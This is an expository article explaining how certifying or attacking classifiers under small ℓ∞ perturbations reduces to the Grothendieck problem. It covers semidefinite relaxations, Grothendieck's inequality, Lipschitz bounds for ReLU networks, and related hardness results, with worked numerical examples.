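# The Grothendieck problem and adversarial robustness

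## What the Grothendieck problem is and why robustness leads to it

The Grothendieck problem is an optimisation problem. Given a matrix of real numbers, the task is to choose a sign, +1 or −1, for each row and each column so that, when each entry is multiplied by the signs of its row and column, the sum of all the entries is as large as possible. It is named after the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who in 1953 proved an inequality comparing this maximum with a quantity that computers can calculate efficiently. In machine learning, adversarial robustness concerns whether a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can alter the answer of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories. Finding the most damaging small change is also a maximisation problem, and for classifiers beyond the simplest kind it is often the Grothendieck problem or a close relative.

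### Adversarial perturbations and robust error

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered each number in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet then put the photograph in a different category.

An input is a vector x* of n numbers, and the classifier answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of a score g(x*). The usual measure of a change z is the size of its largest coordinate, ‖z‖∞ = max |zᵢ|. The changes with ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ form the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ, in which every coordinate may move by at most δ, independently of the others. This ball stands in for the changes a person would not notice, which nobody has defined satisfactorily. An adversarial perturbation of x* is a z in the ball for which g(x* + z) and g(x*) have different signs. *On Robustness to Adversarial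 Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) uses this definition.

The δ-robust error of a classifier f is the probability, over a random input x with correct label y, that some z in the ball makes f(x + z) differ from y. With δ = 0 this is the ordinary test error. A perturbation z is adversarial, by contrast, if f(x + z) differs from f(x). An input that the classifier already gets wrong therefore counts towards the robust error even if no perturbation in the ball changes the classifier's answer.

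### Attacks and certificates

Calculating the robust error exactly requires solving a maximisation over the ball for every test input. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) noted in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that the exact methods of the time could take hours on a single input, even for networks with a few hundred hidden units. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the robust error instead.

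An attack is a procedure that outputs one z in the ball. If that z changes the answer, the classifier is not robust at that input. A failed attack does not prove robustness, because another z might change the answer, so the error rate under an attack is a lower bound on the robust error. A certificate is a proof that no z in the ball changes the answer, and it usually comes from computing an upper bound on the worst-case score. The share of inputs that either lack a certificate or are misclassified before any perturbation is an upper bound on the robust error.

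Confusing the two has misled people. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from their own attack, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The 17.9% is a lower bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues recount that other researchers later found stronger attacks against networks trained this way.

### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier with score g(x) = b·x + c, where b is a vector of weights and c a constant, the strongest attack changes the score by exactly the amount the certificate allows. A perturbation z changes the score by b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ. Each term involves only one coordinate of z, so an attacker can choose each coordinate separately. Setting zᵢ to δ where bᵢ is positive and to −δ where it is negative raises the score by δ|bᵢ| for each i, and the opposite choice lowers it by the same amount. The largest possible change is therefore δ(|b₁|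 + … + |bₙ|) = δ‖b‖₁, where ‖b‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of b.

For b = (3, −2, 0.5), c = 0 and x* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, and ‖b‖₁ = 5.5. With δ = 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.55, to 0.15, so the answer cannot change, and this calculation is a certificate. With δ = 0.2, the score can fall by as much as 1.1. The perturbation (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) moves the input to (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), where the score is 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the answer flips. The boundary between the two cases is δ = 0.7/5.5, or about 0.127.

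The ℓ1 norm also explains why tiny changes can do so much harm in high dimension. If the n weights have average size m, the score can change by as much as δmn, which grows in proportion to n even though no coordinate moves by more than δ. Random noise with mean zero, by contrast, changes the score by zero on average. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the worst case on a logistic regression, a linear classifier, that told handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST collection of digit images. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% with δ = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

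They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly near each input. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the score by its linear approximation at x* and takes the signs of the gradient. The attack often succeeds, but there is evidence against the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its fast-gradient counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Raghunathan and colleagues add that some defences bend the score so sharply near the training points that the linear approximation gives almost no information about the rest of the ball. A bound that holds over the whole ball has to account for how coordinates jointly affect the score.

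### From products of coordinates to signs

The simplest score with such interactions contains products. Suppose the coordinates of the input fall into two groups, p₁, …, pₘ and q₁, …, qₙ, and the score is

c + Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ, with c > 0.

Whether raising p₁ helps or hurts now depends on the values of the q's, so the attacker can no longer choose each coordinate separately. Suppose the input is the origin, where the score is c, and the attacker changes it to pᵢ = uᵢ and qⱼ = vⱼ, with every uᵢ and vⱼ between −δ and δ.

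One part of the linear argument survives. Hold every coordinate fixed except one, and the score is linear in that one, so moving it to δ or to −δ (whichever is better) loses nothing. Doing this for each coordinate in turn leaves a perturbation in which all of them equal ±δ. Write uᵢ = δxᵢ and vⱼ = δyⱼ, where the xᵢ and yⱼ are signs. The change in the score is then δ² Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ, and the largest possible change is δ² times

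max Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ over all xᵢ, yⱼ ∈ {−1, +1}.

This maximisation is the Grothendieck problem. Flipping the sign of every xᵢ flips the sign of the sum, so the score can fall by exactly as much as it can rise. An adversarial perturbation therefore exists precisely when δ² times the maximum exceeds c.

For fixed y, the best xᵢ is the sign of the i-th coordinate of Ay, and the sum becomes ‖Ay‖₁, just as in the linear case. The maximum is therefore the largest ℓ1 norm that Ay can have when ‖y‖∞ ≤ 1. This quantity is the ∞→1 norm of A, written ‖A‖∞→1. Bhattiprolu, Lee and Tulsiani call the task of computing it the "Grothendieck problem" in *Separating the NP-Hardness of the Grothendieck problem from the Little-Grothendieck problem*.

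A 2×2 matrix shows the difficulty. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that the sum is x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ − x₂y₂. The four terms cannot all equal +1, because their product is always −1. At least one is therefore negative, and the maximum is 2 rather than 4.

The origin is a convenient input because the expansion at other inputs has linear terms as well as products. A general quadratic score also has squares and products of variables within one group. Neural networks lead to bilinear forms too. Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the worst-case score of a network with one hidden layer by a maximum of this kind, in which one group of variables represents the input coordinates and the other represents the slopes of the hidden units.

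### Why exact solution is out of reach

Trying every choice of signs works only for small matrices. If each group holds half the pixels of a 28-by-28 image, it has 392 coordinates, so there are 2³⁹² (roughly 10¹¹⁸) choices for y alone.

The Grothendieck problem is NP-hard, which is a reason to expect that no fast algorithm solves it exactly. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. Khot and Naor (2011), in *Grothendieck-Type Inequalities in Combinatorial Optimization*, explain the central hypothesis, P ≠ NP, as the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm can determine, for every network of points and links, whether three colours suffice to colour the points so that linked points always differ. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for this colouring question. One such problem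 is MAX CUT, which asks for a split of a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Alon and Naor, in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality*, showed how to turn any instance of MAX CUT into a matrix whose ∞→1 norm is four times that maximum number of links. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so many particular matrices may still be easy.

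### Semidefinite programs and Grothendieck's inequality

The standard response is to solve an easier problem, in this case a semidefinite program, whose answer is provably close. The unknown in a semidefinite program is a symmetric matrix X, and the objective and constraints are linear in its entries. X must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors, so the program is also a search over vectors in which only their inner products matter. The allowed matrices form a convex set, so the average of two allowed matrices is also allowed. Because the objective is linear, every local maximum over this set is a global maximum. Computing a matrix's eigenvalues shows whether it is positive semidefinite. Khot and Naor describe how these properties make it possible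 to solve such programs to any desired precision in polynomial time.

The semidefinite relaxation of the Grothendieck problem replaces each sign xᵢ by a unit vector uᵢ, each yⱼ by a unit vector vⱼ, and each product xᵢyⱼ by the inner product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩. Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the relaxed maximum is never smaller than the true one, but it can be larger. For the two-by-two matrix above, the maximum over signs is 2. If u₁ and u₂ are at right angles, v₁ is halfway between u₁ and u₂, and v₂ is halfway between u₁ and −u₂, each of the four terms contributes 1/√2, and the sum is 2√2, or about 2.83.

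Grothendieck's inequality limits this excess for all matrices at once. There is a constant K such that, for every matrix A of every size,

max over unit vectors of Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ ≤ K · max over signs of Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ.

Grothendieck stated the result in a different but equivalent form; Khot and Naor credit the matrix version to Joram Lindenstrauss and Aleksander Pełczyński. The smallest K for which the result holds is Grothendieck's constant, K_G. Its exact value is unknown. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is at least 6π/11, about 1.7136, and *A computer-assisted upper bound of 1.7813 for the real Grothendieck constant* (Peng, 2026) proves that it is at most 1.7813. For algorithms, the most important property of K_G is that it does not grow with the size of the matrix.

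### Approximation factors

An approximation factor is a number of at least 1 that bounds how far an algorithm's value can be from the true optimum. For a maximisation problem, an algorithm with factor 2 always finds a solution worth at least half the best one. Some authors quote the reciprocal, as Alon and Naor do when they guarantee 0.56 of the optimum, a factor of about 1.78. Solving the relaxation only estimates the maximum. Finding signs that come near it takes a further step, called rounding, which turns the relaxation's vectors back into signs.

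The relaxed value is an upper bound on how much a perturbation can change the score, so it can be used to certify robustness, and the rounded signs give a concrete perturbation that can be used as an attack. For the earlier two-by-two matrix with c = 1, an adversarial perturbation exists when 2δ² exceeds 1, or δ is above 0.707. The relaxation certifies the input only while 2√2·δ² is below 1, or δ is below 0.595. Between these radii the input is safe, but the relaxation fails to prove it. Grothendieck's inequality bounds the width of this gap for every bilinear score at the origin. If the relaxation fails to certify radius δ, then an adversarial perturbation exists at any radius above √K_G·δ, which is about a third larger than δ. The square root appears because the change in the score grows with the square of the radius.

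The Unique Games Conjecture, a hypothesis stronger than P ≠ NP, implies that no polynomial-time algorithm for the Grothendieck problem has a factor better than K_G. Bhattiprolu and colleagues attribute this result to Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so the result is conditional. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ ≡ cᵢⱼ (mod p), where p is a prime number and the unknowns are whole numbers. If all the equations can hold together, a solution is easy to find by guessing one unknown and working out the others from it. The conjecture is that slightly imperfect systems are much harder. Specifically, for every ε between 0 and 1 there is a prime p for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies more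 than a fraction ε.

### History

Grothendieck found his inequality while studying tensor products of infinite-dimensional spaces, and for decades it was used mainly in functional analysis. Alon and Naor brought it into algorithms in 2004, when they converted known proofs of the inequality into rounding procedures for approximating the cut norm of a matrix. The cut norm is the largest absolute value of the sum of entries in any block of chosen rows and columns, and it differs from the ∞→1 norm by at most a factor of 4. The connection with adversarial examples came in stages. In January 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues relaxed their bilinear bound for one-hidden-layer networks to a semidefinite program, with MAX CUT as their model. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, published by the same three researchers that November, gives a tighter relaxation for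 arbitrary ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. In 2019 Awasthi and colleagues made the link to the Grothendieck problem explicit and used it to prove guarantees for classifiers with quadratic scores and to design attacks on networks.

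## Writing a robustness question as a quadratic maximisation

Let f be a classifier's score and y* its answer at an input x*. An attacker at x* tries to make the following function positive:

g(z) = −y* f(x* + z).

At z = 0, g equals −|f(x*)|, which is normally negative. The robustness question at radius δ is whether the maximum of g over the ball ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ is positive. With more than two classes, f is the current class's score minus one rival's, and an attacker solves one such problem for each rival.

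### Degree-2 threshold classifiers

A degree-2 threshold classifier outputs the sign of a quadratic polynomial f(x) = xᵀQx + qᵀx + r, where Q is a symmetric matrix, q a vector and r a number. (The symbol ᵀ swaps rows and columns, so qᵀx is the inner product of q and x.) Putting x* + z into the polynomial and collecting terms gives

g(z) = zᵀAz + bᵀz + c,

with A = −y*Q, b = −y*(2Qx* + q) and c = −|f(x*)|. Up to its sign, the matrix A is the same for every input. The input affects only b and c.

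If A has zeros on its diagonal and b = 0, then g has its maximum at a corner of the ball, as a bilinear score does. The problem is then to maximise Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over signs x₁, …, xₙ. This is the general quadratic problem on the cube, which much of the literature calls Quadratic Programming. The Grothendieck problem is the special case in which the unknowns fall into two groups and every product contains one unknown from each group.

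One extra unknown is enough to make a linear term quadratic. With z = δx, the linear term is δbᵀx, which we replace by δx₀bᵀx, where x₀ is a new sign. Reversing all the signs, including x₀, leaves the total unchanged, so some optimal solution has x₀ = +1, and its x solves the original problem. The matrix gains one row and one column, with entries δbᵢ/2.

If a diagonal entry aᵢᵢ is positive, the maximum over zᵢ is still at an end of the interval, because g curves upwards in zᵢ. A negative entry can put the maximum strictly inside the interval. For example, −z² + 0.1z is largest at z = 0.05 for any δ above 0.05. Awasthi and colleagues therefore let each coordinate of z take any value between −δ and δ, rather than only −δ or δ.

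### Two-layer ReLU networks

A two-layer ReLU network has one hidden layer and computes f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ relu(wⱼ·x), where relu(t) = max(0, t). The vector wⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, and the number vⱼ is its output weight. The score f(x) is piecewise linear and contains no products of coordinates, but Awasthi and colleagues extract a bilinear form from it using the identity relu(t) = (|t| + t)/2.

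From the attacker's side the hidden units fall into two groups. If −y*vⱼ is positive or zero, unit j never works against the attacker, and otherwise it does. Let A be the matrix with a row ½|vⱼ|wⱼ for each unit in the helpful group, and B the matrix with the same kind of row for each opposing unit. Applying the identity to every unit gives

g(z) = ‖A(x* + z)‖₁ − ‖B(x* + z)‖₁ + c₁ᵀz + c₀,

where c₁ = −½y*Wᵀv, c₀ = c₁ᵀx*, and W is the matrix with rows wⱼ. (The proof in the 2019 paper omits the factor −y* from c₁ and c₀.) The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the largest inner product it has with a vector of signs, so the first norm becomes a maximum over signs yⱼ, one for each helpful unit. The attacker's problem is to maximise

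yᵀAz + (Ax*)ᵀy + c₁ᵀz − Σⱼ |βⱼ + Bⱼ·z| + c₀

over z in the ball and signs y, where Bⱼ is a row of B and β = Bx*. The leading term is the objective of the Grothendieck problem for the matrix A. The next two terms are linear, and an extra sign can absorb them. If B were empty, the problem would therefore be a Grothendieck problem with a border.

B is almost never empty. For f(x*) to have the sign y*, at least one unit must have an output weight of that sign, and such a unit opposes the attacker. Only a network with an added constant or linear term in its output can have a nonzero score and no opposing units.

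The subtracted part breaks the match in two ways. First, −|t| is the smaller of t and −t, so it is a minimum over a sign where |t| is a maximum. The whole problem becomes a maximum over z and y of a minimum over further signs, and Grothendieck's inequality compares only maxima. Second, the best perturbation need not lie at a corner of the ball. Take the network

f(x) = 3 relu(x₁ + x₂) + 3 relu(−x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

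at x* = (0.3, 0.1), where the score is 3·0.4 − 0.2 = 1. With δ = 0.3, the four corners of the ball are the inputs (0, −0.2), (0.6, −0.2), (0, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4). Their scores are 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.8, so the answer is the same at all of them. Yet the perturbation (−0.1, −0.3) leads to (0.2, −0.2), where the first two units are off and the score is −0.4. A search over signs would miss it.

No better reduction can restore a constant factor for all such networks unless P = NP. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating the maximum of a two-layer ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They take the maximum over all inputs, but the problem is also hard over small balls, which can be shown using zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all sums t₁a₁ + … + tₖaₖ, where the aᵢ are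 fixed vectors and each tᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Its furthest reach in a direction z is Σ relu(aᵢ·z). One zonotope lies inside another exactly when it reaches no further in any direction, so containment fails exactly when a certain two-layer network, with output weights +1 and −1, is positive for some input. No polynomial-time algorithm can test containment unless P = NP. Halving z halves the network's score, so if the score is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every ball around the origin. The maximum over such a ball is therefore positive if containment fails and zero if it holds, and an algorithm with any approximation factor would distinguish the two cases.

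### A bound on the gradient

Raghunathan and colleagues avoid the subtraction by bounding how fast the score can change. The change in f from x* to x* + z is the average of ∇f·z along the line between them, where ∇f is the gradient, the vector of f's slopes in each coordinate. As with a linear classifier, each of these inner products is at most δ‖∇f‖₁. The score therefore changes by at most δ times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient in the ball.

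For a two-layer network the gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and s lists the slopes of the hidden units. A ReLU has slope 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on. Working out which combinations of slopes occur in the ball is itself hard, so the bound lets every slope vary freely. Writing M for Wᵀdiag(v), the quantity to compute is

L = max ‖Ms‖₁ over all s with entries 0 or 1.

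Allowing slopes strictly between 0 and 1 would not raise this maximum, because a norm is convex and a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner.

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) calls L the formal global Lipschitz constant. The true Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which |f(x) − f(x̃)| ≤ K‖x − x̃‖∞ for every pair of inputs. The formal constant is the largest gradient norm the network would have if every on-off pattern of its hidden units were possible, so it is never smaller than the true one. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its true constant is 1. Its formal constant is 2, because that would be the gradient if both units were on at once. No input turns both on, apart from the ambiguous case of zero.

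L is nearly an ∞→1 norm, except that the entries of s are 0 or 1 where signs are needed. Two steps remove the difference. Substituting s = (1 + r)/2, where **1** denotes a vector of ones and r a vector of signs, turns the maximum into

½ max tᵀM(r + **1**) over sign vectors t and r.

The fixed vector **1** acts as a linear term, and multiplying it by one more sign τ gives tᵀM(r + τ**1**). If the best solution has τ = −1, reversing t, r and τ together gives an equally good one with τ = +1, so the new sign changes nothing. Hence

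L = ½ ‖[M, M**1**]‖∞→1,

where [M, M**1**] is M with one extra column, the sum of its other columns. (The matrix printed by Raghunathan and colleagues attaches the extra entries to the slopes, when their own formula attaches them to t; Wang and colleagues have the arrangement that agrees with the formula.)

For the three-unit network above, the extended matrix has rows (3, −3, −1, −1) and (3, −3, 1, 1). Its ∞→1 norm is 12, so L = 6. The score at (0.3, 0.1) is 1, so the bound certifies every radius below 1/6. The bound is tight here because the perturbation (−δ, −δ) gives a score of 1 − 6δ for δ up to 0.2, and the answer therefore flips just beyond 1/6.

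Unlike the exact translation, M does not involve x*, so one computation serves every input. However, the maximisation does not produce an attack, because the slopes that achieve the maximum may not occur at any input. Replacing the true constant with the formal one also changes how hard the problem is. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, show that for ReLU networks in general no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the true ℓ∞ constant even within a factor close to the input dimension. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. The formal constant of a two-layer network can be approximated within a constant factor in polynomial time because it is half an ∞→1 norm. Experiments are needed to determine how good the resulting certificates are.

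### Perturbations of bounded Euclidean length

Suppose the attacker may choose any z with Euclidean length ‖z‖₂ ≤ δ. The inner product ∇f·z is then at most δ‖∇f‖₂, so the Euclidean norm of the gradient takes the place of its ℓ1 norm. The same two steps give

max ‖Ms‖₂ = ½ ‖[M, M**1**]‖∞→2,

where the ∞→2 norm of a matrix N is the largest Euclidean length of Nr over sign vectors r. For the three-unit network this comes to √20, or about 4.47, which it reaches when the first and third units are on and the second is off.

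The square of that length is rᵀ(NᵀN)r, and NᵀN is positive semidefinite. Computing an ∞→2 norm is therefore the same as maximising a positive semidefinite quadratic form over signs, which is the little Grothendieck problem. The norm limits the change in the score, and its approximation factor is the square root of the factor for the quadratic form. Wang and colleagues use this to obtain a smaller factor than they have for the ℓ∞ case.

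### More layers

Each further hidden layer contributes another vector of slopes to the gradient, and the slopes multiply. Wang and colleagues write out the case of two hidden layers, f(x) = uᵀrelu(V relu(Wx)), leaving aside the constants added inside the units. The formal constant is then the maximum of

Σᵢⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ tᵢ sⱼ rₖ, with Tᵢⱼₖ = Wⱼᵢ Vₖⱼ uₖ,

over signs tᵢ and slopes sⱼ and rₖ. Every term is a product of three unknowns, so no matrix can hold the coefficients, and Grothendieck's inequality does not apply.

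Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, treat the general case. They call the expression the norm-gradient polynomial, and its degree equals the number of weight matrices. They bound its maximum with linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints. These programs grow quickly with the degree. For MNIST digit images and 100 hidden units, they count about 1.5 million unknowns at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3, before exploiting any missing connections between units. Degree 3 is the lowest that works with two hidden layers. They also describe a version for a single input, which replaces the range from 0 to 1 with bounds on each unit's slope within the ball, then changes variables to restore the original form.

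The known approximation guarantees are also much weaker. For maximising a polynomial whose terms are all products of three of n signs, the best factor known in polynomial time is of order √(n/log n). *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization* (Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) achieves this factor by rounding a semidefinite relaxation, which also gives an upper bound on the maximum. Khot and Naor had achieved the same factor earlier, but without such a bound. Wang and colleagues describe a constant factor for general three-way forms as an open problem, but according to Hsieh and colleagues, known NP-hardness results already rule out every constant for cubic polynomials. Neither statement settles whether a constant factor is possible for neural networks, because their coefficients Tᵢⱼₖ have a special structure. For each fixed j, they form a table whose rows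 are all multiples of one another. Wang and colleagues say that they have no theoretical technique for exploiting this.

The exact translation has a different problem with two hidden layers. Whether a first-layer unit helps the attacker depends on which second-layer units are on, so we can no longer sort the units into A and B in advance.

### A smaller objective or a larger radius

Since exact solution is out of reach, an algorithm has to give something up. One option is to stay inside the ball and accept a smaller value, and the approximation factor measures that loss. The other is to insist on the full value and accept a larger perturbation. An algorithm with radius factor γ returns a point ẑ such that

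‖ẑ‖∞ ≤ γδ and g(ẑ) ≥ max g(z) over ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ.

Awasthi and colleagues choose the second, which the literature on approximation algorithms calls a (1, γ)-bicriteria approximation.

The constant term in g is the reason for their choice. Suppose that g(z) = zᵀAz − 0.04 and that the largest value of zᵀAz in the ball is 0.09. An adversarial perturbation exists because 0.09 exceeds 0.04. But an algorithm with factor 4 for zᵀAz may return a point where zᵀAz is only 0.0225, which makes g negative. In principle an attack needs only some point where g is positive, but the constant can be anything. If an algorithm never reaches the largest value of zᵀAz, the attack fails on a classifier whose constant lies between the value the algorithm reaches and the largest value.

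For a homogeneous quadratic, one with neither linear nor constant terms, the two kinds of factor are interchangeable. Let p(z) = zᵀAz, and note that p(λz) = λ²p(z) for any number λ. Given a radius factor γ, the point ẑ/γ lies in the original ball and

p(ẑ/γ) = p(ẑ)/γ² ≥ (1/γ²) max p(z),

so the approximation factor is γ². Conversely, given a point in the ball with at least 1/γ² of the maximum, multiplying it by γ recovers the full value at radius γδ. In the example, doubling the point raises 0.0225 to 0.09. If the diagonal of A is zero, one can also move the coordinates of ẑ/γ to ±δ without loss, so the result carries over to the general quadratic problem on the cube.

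This exchange fails when g has a linear term, because scaling z by λ multiplies the linear part by λ and the quadratic part by λ². If the quadratic part is negative, enlarging z can lower g. For example, −z² + 0.1z decreases once z exceeds 0.05. A method for arbitrary degree-2 classifiers therefore has to produce the larger perturbation directly. Awasthi and colleagues give such a method, with γ of order √log n.

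Neither kind of relaxation works for two-layer ReLU networks. In the networks built from zonotopes, a score that is nowhere positive in the δ-ball is nowhere positive at any radius. An algorithm with a finite radius factor, however large, would therefore decide zonotope containment. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this for all zonotopes unless P = NP, so any guarantee for these networks needs an additional assumption.

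The gradient bound on the change in the score is δL, which grows linearly with δ. Overestimating L by a factor of α therefore shrinks the certified radius by a factor of α, rather than √α as in the quadratic case.

### Finding a perturbation or certifying that none exists

Suppose an efficient algorithm has radius factor γ for the functions f(x* + z) and −f(x* + z). Then, by Proposition 4.1 of Awasthi and colleagues, there is an efficient procedure that, given x* and δ, either finds an adversarial perturbation ẑ with ‖ẑ‖∞ ≤ γδ or certifies that no adversarial perturbation z has ‖z‖∞ ≤ δ.

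For the proof, compute y* and run the algorithm on g(z) = −y*f(x* + z). It returns some ẑ with ‖ẑ‖∞ ≤ γδ.

- If g(ẑ) > 0, then f(x* + ẑ) has the opposite sign to y*, so ẑ is an adversarial perturbation of the permitted size.
- If g(ẑ) < 0, the guarantee gives max g(z) ≤ g(ẑ) < 0 over the δ-ball. Every f(x* + z) in that ball then has the sign y*, and the input is robust at radius δ.
- If g(ẑ) = 0, the convention that a score of zero counts as +1 decides. When y* = −1, the answer at x* + ẑ is +1, so ẑ is adversarial. When y* = +1, the guarantee gives f(x* + z) ≥ 0 throughout the δ-ball, so the answer is +1 everywhere in it. ∎

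If the algorithm fails to find an adversarial perturbation, that failure is a proof of robustness, unlike the failure of an ordinary attack, because the algorithm's guarantee limits what any other perturbation could have achieved. The argument does not require f to be a polynomial, and Awasthi and colleagues repeat it for two-layer networks, provided a suitable algorithm exists for the problem with the subtracted part. The argument also works for randomised algorithms. Evaluating f at x* + ẑ shows whether a proposed perturbation works, so only a certificate can be wrong, and the probability of this is at most the probability that the algorithm fails to meet its guarantee.

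The two outcomes refer to different radii, and either is correct in the range between them. For example, the classifier sign(z₁z₂ − 0.04) has a score of −0.04 at the origin, so y* = −1 and g(z) = z₁z₂ − 0.04. The matrix A has zeros on the diagonal and ½ off it. Within radius δ the largest value of g is δ² − 0.04, which reaches zero at δ = 0.2, so the answer first flips at (0.2, 0.2).

Now let γ = 2. For δ above 0.2, some perturbation within δ flips the answer, so a certificate would be false and the procedure must find a flip. For δ below 0.1, even the enlarged radius 2δ is less than 0.2, so no flip exists within it and the procedure must certify. At δ = 0.15 it may do either, because the algorithm only has to return a point with coordinates of size at most 0.3 and product at least 0.0225. If it returns (0.15, 0.15), then g = −0.0175 and the procedure correctly certifies radius 0.15. If it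 returns (0.3, 0.3), then g = 0.05 and the procedure correctly reports a perturbation of size 0.3. In general, if δ* is the smallest radius at which the answer flips, the procedure must find a perturbation for δ above δ* and must certify for δ below δ*/γ.

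## Relaxing and rounding the basic problem

For an m × n matrix A, let OPT(A) be its ∞→1 norm and SDP(A) be the value of its semidefinite relaxation, the maximum of Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ over unit vectors uᵢ and vⱼ. Jean-Louis Krivine's 1977 proof of Grothendieck's inequality shows how to round the optimal vectors to signs that give, on average, an objective value of at least 56% of OPT(A).

### The vector program

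The vectors may have any number of dimensions, but m + n always suffice, because m + n vectors span a space of at most that many dimensions. Signs are one-dimensional unit vectors, so SDP(A) ≥ OPT(A).

The relaxation can be written as a semidefinite program whose variable X is the N×N matrix of inner products of all N = m + n vectors. X must be positive semidefinite, and its diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths of the vectors, must equal 1. The objective uses only the entries that pair some uᵢ with some vⱼ. Factorising X with the Cholesky decomposition recovers the vectors.

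Khot and Naor quote a polynomial-time guarantee for such programs that requires, besides the eigenvalue test, a known ball inside the set of allowed matrices and a larger ball containing the set. Both balls can be centered at the identity matrix, using the entries of X above the diagonal as coordinates. The identity stays positive semidefinite when these entries change by a vector of length up to ½, so the set contains a ball of radius ½. No entry of X can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the whole set lies within distance N of the identity.

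### The dual program

A numerical solver stops at a nearly optimal X, whose value is slightly below SDP(A) and may even be below OPT(A). A certificate needs a number that is definitely not too small, and the dual program supplies one. Its unknowns are a number sᵢ for each row and a number tⱼ for each column, and the task is to minimise

½(s₁ + … + sₘ + t₁ + … + tₙ)

subject to the condition that the N×N matrix

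D = [ diag(s), −A ; −Aᵀ, diag(t) ]

is positive semidefinite, where the semicolon separates the upper blocks from the lower ones.

Any s and t that meet this condition give an upper bound, whether or not they are optimal. To see this, take any signs x and y and join them into one vector z. Then

0 ≤ zᵀDz = Σᵢ sᵢ + Σⱼ tⱼ − 2 Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢyⱼ,

so half the sum of the s's and t's is at least Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ. Applying the same inequality to each coordinate of a list of unit vectors and adding the results shows that it is also at least SDP(A). The smallest dual value equals SDP(A), because the identity matrix satisfies the constraints of the original program with all its eigenvalues strictly positive.

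One feasible point can be computed without a solver. Let σ be the largest singular value of A, which is the greatest Euclidean length of Ay over vectors y of length 1. Setting every sᵢ to σ√(n/m) and every tⱼ to σ√(m/n) makes D positive semidefinite and gives the bound σ√(mn). If a solver returns a slightly infeasible point, where the smallest eigenvalue of D is −ε, adding ε to all N numbers sᵢ and tⱼ makes D positive semidefinite and raises the bound by Nε/2.

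For a bilinear score at the origin, a dual point of value b certifies every radius δ for which δ²b is below the score's constant term. Checking the certificate requires one test of whether a matrix is positive semidefinite.

### Rounding with a random hyperplane

The simplest way to turn the vectors into signs is to draw a vector g of independent standard Gaussian numbers and set

xᵢ = sign⟨g, uᵢ⟩ and yⱼ = sign⟨g, vⱼ⟩.

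The hyperplane perpendicular to g divides the space in two, and the sign of a vector records which side it is on. For two unit vectors u and v at an angle θ, only the part of g in their common plane matters, and every direction in that plane is equally likely. The hyperplane then separates u from v with probability θ/π, so the expected product of their signs is 1 − 2θ/π. Since ⟨u, v⟩ = cos θ and arcsin(cos θ) = π/2 − θ,

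E[xᵢyⱼ] = (2/π) arcsin⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩.

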